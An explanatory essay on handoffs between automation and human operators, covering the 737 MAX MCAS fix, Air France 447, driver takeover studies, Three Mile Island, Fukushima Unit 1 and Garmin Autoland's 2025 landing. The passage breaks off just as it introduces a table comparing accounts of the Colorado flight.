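The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only if they agree. If they disagree, the computer cannot identify the faulty one, as it might with three sensors, but it can leave MCAS off and the pilots fly without it. This check does not depend on knowing why a sensor failed, and it would have caught both the 20° error on the Lion Air flights and the 59° error on the Ethiopian one.

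The comparison would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way. To limit the harm in that case, MCAS can now act only once each time the measured angle becomes too high, and it cannot act again until the angle returns to a low value. In the illustrative example, this would leave the aircraft 0.5° out of trim instead of 2.5°.

The software also stops moving the stabiliser before the elevators become too weak for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch. Boeing says that pilots will always be able to override MCAS with the control column, so they no longer need to identify the fault or find the cutout switches first. This design is closer to the soft limits on Boeing's 777.

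The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. During the review, engineers found an extremely unlikely flight-computer fault that did not involve MCAS but would have required pilots to respond promptly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the trim commands of the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency likewise extended its investigation from MCAS to the whole flight control system, according to its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

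Boeing also fixed a warning that should have alerted the crews that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The warning was supposed to be standard on every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. It now works on all of them. Airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before returning it to service.

A bad sensor can still set off confusing alarms even if MCAS stays off. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more pilot training, which should help crews recognise the pattern. The NTSB had recommended a more ambitious remedy, in which the FAA would develop standards for diagnostic systems that show pilots which action to take first when one failure sets off several alarms, and then require such systems on all airliners.

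## Air France Flight 447: when people are the backup

Whereas the 737 MAX pilots had to fight a function that kept activating, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over when the automation disconnected as designed. Their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Within about a minute of the disconnection, they had taken the aircraft outside the limits in which it could fly. It fell into the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

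### Three probes in the same cloud

An airliner calculates its airspeed from two pressures. Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes, measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and sensors on the fuselage measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three Pitot probes, which feed three independent computers.

The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes. At high altitude these crystals bounce off the outside of an aircraft without leaving ice that a pilot could see, but they can collect inside a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The blockage usually clears after a minute or two. The three separate measuring systems gave little protection against this common-cause failure because all three probes were flying through the same crystals.

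The computers on Flight 447 rejected false data, unlike those on Qantas Flight 72, which acted on it. One of their checks triggers if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second, and the airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched from normal law to alternate law, which has no protection against a stall.

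The aircraft was harder to fly after the handoff. In this version of alternate law, moving the sidestick left or right moved the roll surfaces directly, while moving it back or forward still commanded a g-load, as in normal law. Thrust was also too low for level flight. The automation had just reduced it to slow the aircraft slightly, and the disconnection froze the engines near that setting, with their fans at 84% of the reference speed instead of the roughly 95% needed.

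The captain had left for a scheduled rest eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He had 807 hours on the A330 and A340 family, and his colleague on the left had 4,479.

### From the disconnection to the sea

The aircraft rolled 8° to the right in the first two seconds. The pilot flying responded with large side-to-side stick movements, which kept the aircraft rolling. He also pulled back on the stick, raising the nose to 11° within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

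The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. The computers use airspeed to correct the altitude reading, so the blocked probes had also made his display show a false loss of about 330 feet, and he may have been trying to regain it. He had also wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time before the emergency. Or he may have been concentrating so hard on levelling the wings that he did not notice he was raising the nose.

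A climb like this uses up speed. If an aircraft climbs a height h without gaining or losing energy, its speed falls from v₁ to

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh).

An A330 at this altitude typically has a true airspeed of 237 m/s. Climbing 3,000 feet (914 m) reduces that to about 196 m/s, a loss of some 80 knots. At the initial speed and height, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the one that sets off the stall warning, a margin equivalent to around 40 knots.

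| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The left-hand pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 44 s | After his colleague tells him to descend, the pilot flying has lowered the nose to about 6° |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues; he applies full thrust and pulls back |
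| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds are correct and agree, at 185 knots; the aircraft is near 38,000 ft |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; within seconds the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot flying pushes the nose down, and the warning returns |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, still stalled |

The original fault was therefore gone by the end of the first minute. When the continuous warning began, the pilots could still have recovered by lowering the nose and descending. A minute and a half later the angle of attack was about 40°, and the BEA thought only a very determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control.

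### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on small vanes that measure the angle of attack by aligning with the airflow. They need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angles as invalid and switch the warning off, mainly to prevent false alarms.

In the stall, air struck the fuselage from far below instead of from the front, so the Pitot probes measured much less than the true speed. The aircraft's last recorded descent rate and ground speed combine to about 150 knots, ignoring wind. But the measured values fell below the 60-knot threshold, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds even though the angle of attack had passed 40°.

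When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, as the situation required, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots, and the computers treated the angle readings as valid again. The angles were still far too high, so the stall warning returned. A pilot judging his actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling back ended the stall and pushing forward caused it.

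It isn't clear that anyone on board reasoned this way, because none of the pilots mentioned the stall warning. The BEA thinks its stopping and starting confused the captain, who came back to a falling aircraft without having seen the climb. By then it was probably too late to recover. The warning's logic better explains why the crew never worked out what was wrong than why the aircraft stalled. The BEA suggested that a stall warning that always stays active might be better, although that would bring back some of the false alarms the 60-knot rule prevents.

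### Two sidesticks that do not move together

On a 737 the two control columns are linked, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. The A330's sidesticks are independent. If both pilots move them at once, the computers add the two commands together, up to the limit of what one stick can command. If one pilot pulled halfway back while the other pushed halfway forward, the commands would cancel out, and neither pilot would feel the other's input. Either pilot can press a button to shut out the other stick.

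About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying said he had no control of the aircraft. His colleague announced "controls to the left" and took priority, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. About 40 seconds before impact, both sticks were again moving at the same time. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, both pilots had pre-emptability, as the 737 MAX pilots and MCAS did.

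These conflicts came after the aircraft had stalled, so they cannot have started the accident. The hidden sticks probably mattered more in the first 45 seconds. The left-hand pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. When he saw the nose come down somewhat, he went back to looking for the fault, probably because, in the BEA's view, he thought his colleague was correcting the climb. With linked controls he might have felt that the other pilot was still pulling. But his altimeter and attitude display also showed the climb, and he was too busy to keep watching them.

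### Diagnosing the fault while flying

The pilots noticed the autopilot disconnection first, because it came with a loud alarm, and the faulty airspeed only some seconds later. Airbus had designed the check on sudden speed drops to detect blocked probes, so the computers had in effect identified the fault, but the crew received no message that the airspeed was unreliable. The central display instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle and the change of control law, in messages that quickly replaced one another. The left-hand pilot read them out in a disorganised way and found no procedure to follow.

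Other cues pointed in the wrong direction:

- The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. Pilots also learn to fear overspeed, and the pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for it. At one point he said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust.
- The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to steer, vanished with the autopilot but came back by itself when two speeds agreed. Just before the continuous stall warning, it had switched to a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.
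- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The stall warning itself was a voice with no specific visual signal to go with it.

The left-hand pilot also switched his colleague's display to a different source of air data, apparently to give him a reliable one. This prolonged the false speed reading, because the original source was about to become correct.

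The pilots did not need to diagnose the problem to survive the first minute. Alternate law still held the aircraft almost level if nobody moved the stick backwards or forwards, so at first they would have needed only small corrections to keep the wings level. They would then have had to add thrust, because otherwise the aircraft would have slowed down and eventually stalled, even if nobody touched the stick.

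Other crews had been similarly confused. The BEA studied earlier flights on which an A330 or A340 lost its airspeed readings in cruise and found that none of the crews had used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Those flights ended safely. Flight 447 differed in its sustained climb. Failing to recognise the fault and disbelieving the stall warning seem to have been normal reactions to this handoff. That is a serious criticism of a design that relied on the crew to recognise the fault and believe the warning.

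### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described most of this problem in 1983, writing mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers people unreliable will automate whatever can be automated and leave the operator with the rest. The operator must then check that the automation is working and take over when it is not, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

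Manual skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to move a control and when. A once-experienced operator may therefore be inexperienced by the time of the takeover and tend to overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth around its target. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's corrections are causing the swings. The side-to-side rolling of Flight 447 closely fits this description. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in six months but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so little of that time can have been manual flying, and almost none of it at cruising altitude.

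Diagnosis suffers as well, because people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and understand it properly only if they have seen it work. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who has to act within seconds can't do this. The captain of Flight 447 was even worse off because he had missed the first minute and a half of the emergency.

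People also cannot make up for this by watching closely. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can help, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as happened with the ice on the ATR-72. For this reason, Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously.

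She concludes that operators need to be more skilled and less busy than average when they take over, but automation tends to produce the opposite. The most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

This argument is based on the nature of the task, with support from a few studies. It doesn't show how often takeovers go wrong or that manual control would be safer. Pilots who flew by hand across the Atlantic would keep their skills, but they would also get tired and make mistakes on every flight. Bainbridge did not propose abandoning automation. She thought the response to failures that develop within seconds had to be automatic. If engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

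### How long drivers need to take back control

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators, where a car signals its driver to resume control. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions with longer average times.

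The spread of takeover times matters more for safety than the mean, because a car that allows only the median time gives half of its drivers too little. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people took back control from an automated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.5 seconds and about 810 metres in 26.

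A driver can also take hold of the wheel quickly without being in control of the car. In 2013, Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with less time responded sooner but generally drove worse. Flight 447 would count as a success by the usual measure of takeover time, because the pilot flying said "I have the controls" almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected. These experiments probably also understate the difficulty because participants knew they were in a study and would likely be asked to take over.

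### Three crashes in which nobody took over

All these experiments start with a request to take over. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. Once it calculated that a collision was imminent, it held back its response for one second, a delay Uber added to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but she had been looking at her phone, and the alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact.

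Ford's BlueCruise also relies on the driver to notice dangers that the car misses. On certain motorways, it steers the car and controls its speed. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 in which cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

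BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to slow down for other traffic. Ford designed this function to ignore, above 65 mph, any vehicle that its sensors had not detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause needless braking. Ford told investigators that it would not expect its current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate function, to respond in conditions like these either. In practice, it was largely up to the driver to avoid stationary obstacles at high speed.

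A camera was supposed to make sure the driver was ready. It gave an alert when the driver looked away from the road for five seconds, but a glance ahead of only 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the road only about 4% of the time without triggering the alert.

The San Antonio driver came close to this. In the last five seconds, during which the car covered about 167 metres, he looked repeatedly at the central screen, where the navigation directions would have appeared, and looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

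In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. She was also driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the NTSB found that the collision warning and brakes would have been more likely to help at the speed limit.

The NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. That is partly fair, since in both cases the driver of the car in front had swerved around the stopped vehicles. But the drivers who crashed had come to rely too heavily on the automation, a risk one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, and the safeguard against overreliance did not work.

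### What might help

Training is a better remedy for pilots than for drivers because airlines can require it. Both co-pilots of Flight 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise produced none of the many failure messages that appeared in the real event, and trainees largely knew what was coming. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, where the margins are different and full thrust helps much more. The BEA concluded that such sessions could not reproduce the shock of a real failure.

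Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. A suitable strategy here would be to hold a known pitch and thrust before trying to find out what has failed. Crews must practise it often enough to be able to do it despite the shock, and even then some will get it wrong.

Better driver monitoring would address the weakness that the San Antonio crash exposed. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period and detect phones held in the driver's line of sight. It also wants automatic emergency braking, which drivers can currently switch off, to be on whenever BlueCruise is. These changes are sensible and fairly cheap. But monitoring can only establish that someone is looking at the road, and the pilots of Flight 447 were awake and looking at their instruments.

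An earlier warning would help both pilots and drivers, but it is often unavailable. The probes on Flight 447 iced up within seconds. On the road, giving a driver ten seconds at 70 mph means recognising an obstacle more than 300 metres away, where the sensors are least reliable and false alarms most likely. A clearer explanation at the handoff would have been easier to provide in the aircraft, where a single message that the airspeed was unreliable could have directed the crew to the right procedure.

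The machine could also keep control for longer. The A330's attitude instruments still worked, and the blockage was likely to clear within a minute or two. A simple backup of the kind Sha recommended might have held the pitch and set a suitable thrust while the pilots worked out what had happened. Engineers would have to show that this was safe in turbulence and for other causes of lost airspeed, and pilots would need a way to override it. But it would have given the crew the time that Bainbridge thought people need before taking over a process they have not been controlling.

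## Nuclear reactors: Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Reactor designers try to keep operators from having to diagnose a fault while already in control, which the pilots of Flight 447 had to do. When a measurement crosses a limit, an automatic protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling, so the operators can work out afterwards what went wrong. However, operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 cut back emergency cooling that the reactor needed, and automatic logic at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 closed valves on a cooling system while operators still needed it.

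### Four channels and a vote

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999), a reactor's protection system includes everything from the sensors to the signals that shut the reactor down or start safety equipment, such as the pumps that inject water into the core. A shutdown stops the chain reaction within seconds. But the radioactive material in the fuel still produces heat, about 6% of full power at first and roughly 1% several hours later, and the fuel will eventually melt if nothing removes the heat.

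A typical system measures each important quantity, such as pressure, through four independent channels. Each channel signals for a shutdown if its reading crosses the limit, and the system shuts down the reactor when at least two channels signal. Suppose channel A is faulty and never signals, while channel B is faulty and always signals.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
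| Normal operation | No | Yes | No | No | 1 | The reactor keeps running |
| Real emergency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | The reactor shuts down |

The system gives the right result in both situations even with two faulty channels. A wrong reading also counts as only one vote, however extreme, whereas the computers on Qantas Flight 72 averaged a very wrong angle with a correct one.

Now suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of failing to vote in an emergency and a 1% chance of voting falsely at other times. A two-out-of-four system misses an emergency only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of

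4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004.

It shuts down falsely if at least two channels vote falsely, which has a probability of about 0.0006. The table compares this voting rule with others.

| Votes needed | Misses a real emergency | Shuts down falsely |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

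With two channels, designers can reduce missed emergencies only by accepting more false shutdowns, or vice versa. Going from three channels to four makes missed emergencies about 75 times rarer and only doubles the rate of false shutdowns. The fourth channel also lets engineers take one channel out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

These figures hold only if the channels fail independently. Common-cause failures, such as a calibration error shared by all four, would make missed emergencies much more likely.

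Designers also have to choose what happens when the protection system loses power. This is easy for a shutdown. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction if the power fails. The choice can be much harder for a valve, because its safe position may depend on what else has gone wrong.

### Three Mile Island: the operators cut back the cooling

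Early on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically. The auxiliary supply should have taken over, but closed valves had disabled both of its trains, according to a 1979 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bulletin. Meanwhile, rising pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit had opened a relief valve, which stuck open when the pressure fell.

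Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Coolant kept escaping and the pressure kept falling, so after about two minutes the protection system started high-pressure injection, which pumps water into the circuit. This was the correct response to a leak, but less than three minutes later the operators switched off one of the pumps and cut back the flow from the other.

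They did this because the pressuriser, a tank that is connected to the circuit and controls its pressure, was filling up. Their training had taught them to prevent it from filling completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure. The pressuriser is normally the only part of the circuit that contains steam, so its water level shows roughly how much water the whole circuit holds. The NRC later explained that the reactor vessel had no level gauge of its own because it was always full during normal operation.

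The level reading was probably accurate, but it no longer indicated how much water was in the whole circuit, as the operators thought it did. The leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. Suppose 10 m³ of water had escaped through the valve while steam elsewhere had pushed 15 m³ into the pressuriser. The pressuriser would then hold 5 m³ more than before, although the circuit as a whole held 10 m³ less.

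Two other readings were together a sign of a leak. The pressure was falling while the coolant temperature stayed about the same, which brings water closer to boiling. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought this should have alerted the operators. The operators took more than two hours to stop the leak and more than four to realise their mistake about the injection, by which time much of the core had melted.

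The case for limiting human override is very strong at Three Mile Island. The protection system had responded correctly to the pressure, and the commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Leaving it on would also have done little harm if there had been no leak. If melting the core is 1,000 times as bad as injecting unnecessary water, an operator should stop the injection only when more than 99.9% sure that there is no leak, and a rising level in one tank was far too little evidence for that.

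Permanently locking the injection on would still have been a mistake. If the relief valve had closed properly, continued injection would have filled the pressuriser and forced water out through the safety valves, so operators would eventually have had to stop it. Procedures adopted after the accident therefore leave the decision to operators, but require them to check that the coolant is well below its boiling point before they cut the flow. That check would have exposed the error during the accident.

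### Running to completion

The rule that protective actions must run to completion predates Three Mile Island. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide by the NRC's predecessor, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, required an action to "go to completion" once an operator had started it. Theguide took this requirement from a 1971 standard by IEEE, an association of engineers.

The completion rule solves a problem like the chattering in Simplex designs. Suppose low pressure triggers the injection pumps, and the water they add raises the pressure back above the limit. If the pumps stopped at that point, the pressure would fall again and restart them, possibly many times. Under the rule, they keep running even after the low-pressure signal has cleared.

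IEEE Standard 603, the successor to the 1971 standard, also requires deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. Heil (1986) recounts in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* that people voting on the 1980 edition asked whether this requirement ruled out control functions that stop a safety system automatically, and that the committee clarified the text. The NRC later incorporated the 1991 edition into US regulations (NRC, 1998), and IEEE (2009) kept a clause on completing protective actions.

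So the standard prevents a protective action from lapsing by itself or ending by accident, but it would not have stopped the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted deliberately.

Designers can also make sure that nobody needs to act for an initial period, which ONR's guidance in Britain sets at 30 minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the injection within five minutes, long before such a plant would have needed them to act. But such a plant may still let operators intervene during that period, unless it also follows ONR's rule against negating a correct safety action.

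Japan also had a 30-minute figure, but it was an assumption about how soon power would return, and it proved badly wrong at Fukushima. A working group of the Science Council of Japan (2017) explains in *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* that a 1977 guideline required reactors to cope with a "short" loss of all AC power, which in practice meant 30 minutes or less.

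### A condenser that needed open valves

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that could work without pumps. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses, and returns to the reactor by natural circulation. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours, according to the American Nuclear Society.

Unit 1 had two such systems, called trains A and B. Each had four motor-driven valves, and steam could circulate only if all four were open. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and ran on AC power. Valves 2 and 3 were outside it and ran on DC power. Normally only valve 3 was closed, and operators used it to start and stop the train.

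The earthquake on 11 March 2011 shut the reactor down and cut the external power supply. Valves on the main steam pipes, which are designed to close when they lose power, closed two minutes after the earthquake, according to an IAEA timeline. This separated the reactor from its normal cooling system. The pressure rose, and both trains of the isolation condenser started automatically. The following sequence comes from the Science Council's working group and from *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011) by TEPCO, which ran the plant.

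| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake strikes |
| 14:52 | Both trains start automatically |
| 15:03 | The operators stop both trains |
| 15:17–15:34 | They run train A three times, for about two minutes each |
| 15:34 | They close valve 3A for the last time before the tsunami |
| 15:37 | Flooding cuts AC and DC power |
| 18:18 | Some DC power returns; the operators open 2A and 3A |
| 18:25 | They close 3A |
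| 21:30 | They reopen 3A |
| 23:50 | The site director recognises that the condenser is not working |

When the operators stopped the condenser early on, they were following the operating manual and their training. Both trains together cooled the reactor faster than 55°C per hour, the limit set to prevent excessive thermal stress. The tsunami happened to arrive about three minutes after the operators had paused the condenser.

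### The isolation logic

The condenser's pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so a broken pipe could release radioactive material. An isolation system closed all four valves if it detected a break. It also sent the closing signal if its DC control power failed, because it could no longer detect a break without that power.

A valve could close only if its motor still had power. According to the working group, if DC power failed first, the inner valves would close while AC power lasted, and the outer ones would stay as they were; if AC power failed first, the outer valves would close and the inner ones would stay open. The flood cut both supplies at almost the same time, and nobody knows the exact order.

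The isolation logic seems to have moved both sets of valves. At 18:18 the indicator lights showed that valves 2A and 3A were both closed. The operators had been using only 3A, so the logic had presumably closed 2A before the valve's motor lost power.

TEPCO inferred the state of the inner valves from the water in train A's tank. Before the tsunami, heat from the reactor mainly warmed this water, which reached about 100°C around the time the wave arrived. The tank was still close to 80% full at that point, but an inspection in October found it at 65%. Most of the missing water must therefore have boiled away after the tsunami, so some steam was still getting through valves 1A and 4A. TEPCO concluded that these valves had not closed completely. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan, whose analysis the working group reports, thought they had almost closed.

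These conclusions are compatible, but they do not explain why the condenser removed so little heat later that night. TEPCO suggested that hydrogen, which forms when overheated fuel reacts with steam, had collected in the condenser's pipes and blocked heat transfer. TEPCO's 2015 list of unresolved questions still included the effect of hydrogen and how the reactor would have behaved if the condenser had worked.

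Investigators also disagreed about whether the earthquake had already broken a pipe. Japan's parliamentary investigation did not rule out a small leak, partly because a worker had seen water on the fourth floor of the reactor building. Japan's nuclear regulator later attributed that water to sloshing from the spent fuel pool. The working group concluded that no significant leak had occurred, because simulations showed that even a leak of 0.23 m³ per hour would have raised the containment pressure faster than the instruments recorded. If that is right, the isolation was a false takeover, because no pipe had broken.

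### Would leaving the valves alone have helped?

Unit 2 had a different cooling system, in which steam from the reactor drove a pump. Its valves were designed to "fail as is", meaning they stay in position when they lose power. The operators restarted this system at 15:39, two minutes before Unit 2 lost power, and it ran for about 70 hours. The core melted after the system stopped because the staff had not got other cooling working in time.

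According to the working group's timeline, valve 3A in Unit 1 was closed when the power failed, so a valve designed to fail as is would have stayed closed. This is hard to reconcile with the group's argument that the same design would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours after the tsunami. The design would have helped at 18:18, when the operators could have restarted train A by opening one valve, because the other three would already have been open. That might have been valuable, though by then the reactor had gone more than two and a half hours without effective cooling.

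The Atomic Energy Society thought the operators could perhaps also have started train B by connecting a portable battery to its two outer valves, because it believed the inner valves had stayed almost fully open. TEPCO had listed the position of the inner valves as unknown.

Valves designed to stay in position when control power is lost have their own risk, because they would let a real leak continue during a blackout. The logic instead closed the valves on any loss of control power. That is sensible if only that circuit has failed, since the reactor then has other ways to cool itself. It makes much less sense when all power is gone and the condenser is the only cooling left, because a pipe break at that moment is unlikely and losing the condenser would do the most harm.

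Three Mile Island had the opposite weakness. Its containment was not automatically isolated for nearly four hours, even though coolant was escaping from the reactor.

### The operators' decisions after the tsunami

The operators opened valves 2A and 3A at 18:18 and saw steam coming from the condenser, but it soon stopped. They suspected that the inner valves had closed or that the tank had lost its water, and they had no supply line ready to refill it. At 18:25 they closed 3A. By 21:30 a diesel fire pump was running that could refill the tank, and the light for 3A was flickering. The operators feared they might not get another chance to open the valve, so they opened it again.

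The October inspection showed that the tank had plenty of water, so one of the reasons for stopping at 18:25 was mistaken. The decision may not have changed the outcome, because if the inner valves were almost closed, leaving 3A open for those three hours would have provided little cooling.

The larger failure was that staff in the emergency response centre, in another building, believed the condenser was still working. The government's Investigation Committee notes in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* that shift supervisors in the control rooms were responsible for decisions during an accident. The operators knew they had closed the valve, but the site director did not recognise the problem until almost midnight. The working group thinks the staff could have prepared to inject water with a fire engine earlier if they had known.

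The water-level gauge added to the confusion. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains that the gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column of known height. A difference of 77.5 kPa covered a range of 8 m, or about 9.7 kPa per metre. If heat boiled away 1 m of the reference column, the gauge would read about 1 m too high. That evening it showed water above the top of the fuel, shortly before workers found the reactor building too radioactive to enter.

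Locking the operators out of the controls would not have saved Unit 1. If the condenser had been required to keep running once started, valve 3A would have stayed open at 15:37, but the isolation logic would still have closed valve 2A and nearly closed the inner valves. Preventing the operators from overriding the isolation would have been worse, because they could not have reopened any of the valves at 18:18.

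The operators at Unit 1 already had the authority to override the automation. For most of the afternoon, however, they had no power to move the valves and no working instruments to show valve positions, and they had never trained for a loss of both AC and DC power. The flood had disabled both the automation and the means of overriding it, a common-cause failure. A more useful override would have had its own battery, its own indicator of valve position, and a way to operate the inner valves, which ran on AC power inside a containment that nobody could enter during the accident.

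## Garmin Autoland in 2025: a takeover with both pilots conscious

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and an automatic system took control. The two pilots could have cancelled it with one button, whereas the operators at Fukushima had no working override. The pilots left the system on until it had landed the aircraft near Denver.

This was the first complete use of Garmin's Emergency Autoland in a real emergency. Garmin designed the system for flights on which nobody on board can fly the plane. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that Autoland was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots did not answer the radio for nearly four hours, and all six people on board died when the plane crashed. Autoland has to complete the flight, whereas Auto GCAS rescues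 an unconscious fighter pilot with a single manoeuvre.

### How Autoland flies and lands the aircraft

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists three events that can start it automatically: a long period without pilot input, unstable flight that makes the autopilot hold the aircraft level for some time, and a loss of cabin pressure.

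After a loss of pressure, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode acts first. By default it turns the aircraft 90° to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, where pilots short of oxygen may recover. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system then checks for pilot input, and Autoland takes over only if there is none. Twin & Turbine's *Emergency Autoland in 3 minutes* (2023) gives the wait as one minute. The Civil Aviation Authority describes a two-minute delay in which the pilot can cancel an automatic activation.

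Autoland then follows a fixed sequence:

1. It sets the transponder to the emergency code, 7700, and broadcasts a mayday call on the frequency the pilot last used.
2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close, so that controllers have time to move other traffic.
3. It chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It considers the weather, terrain and runway length, and the runway must have a published GPS approach.
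4. It announces "pilot incapacitation", its position, the chosen runway and the minutes left until landing. It repeats this on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, and near the airport on the local frequency.
5. It flies to the start of the final approach, circles there if it is too high, and lowers the flaps and landing gear.
6. It uses GPS and a radio altimeter to time the flare, in which the nose rises just before touchdown.
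7. It brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines, which on the King Air happens below 5 knots, according to King Air Magazine (2023).

The pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on its control panel. While Garmin was seeking approval, The Air Current's *Emergency Autoland puts Garmin on the bleeding edge of autonomous flying* reported that the FAA had the 737 MAX crashes in mind and wanted pilots to be able to switch the system off easily. Regulations also forbid Autoland from overpowering the controls. This protects a conscious pilot, but Autoland may be unable to save an aircraft if its pilot has passed out and slumped over the yoke.

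### What happened over Colorado

Almost all the public information about what happened in the cockpit comes from Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the King Air. Its pilots were repositioning the aircraft from Aspen with no passengers. They had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the flight.

Some outside evidence comes from Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, which draws on a recording of the tower frequency and an interview with Ryan Barstad, a pilot flying nearby. The table compares the operator's account with the other evidence.

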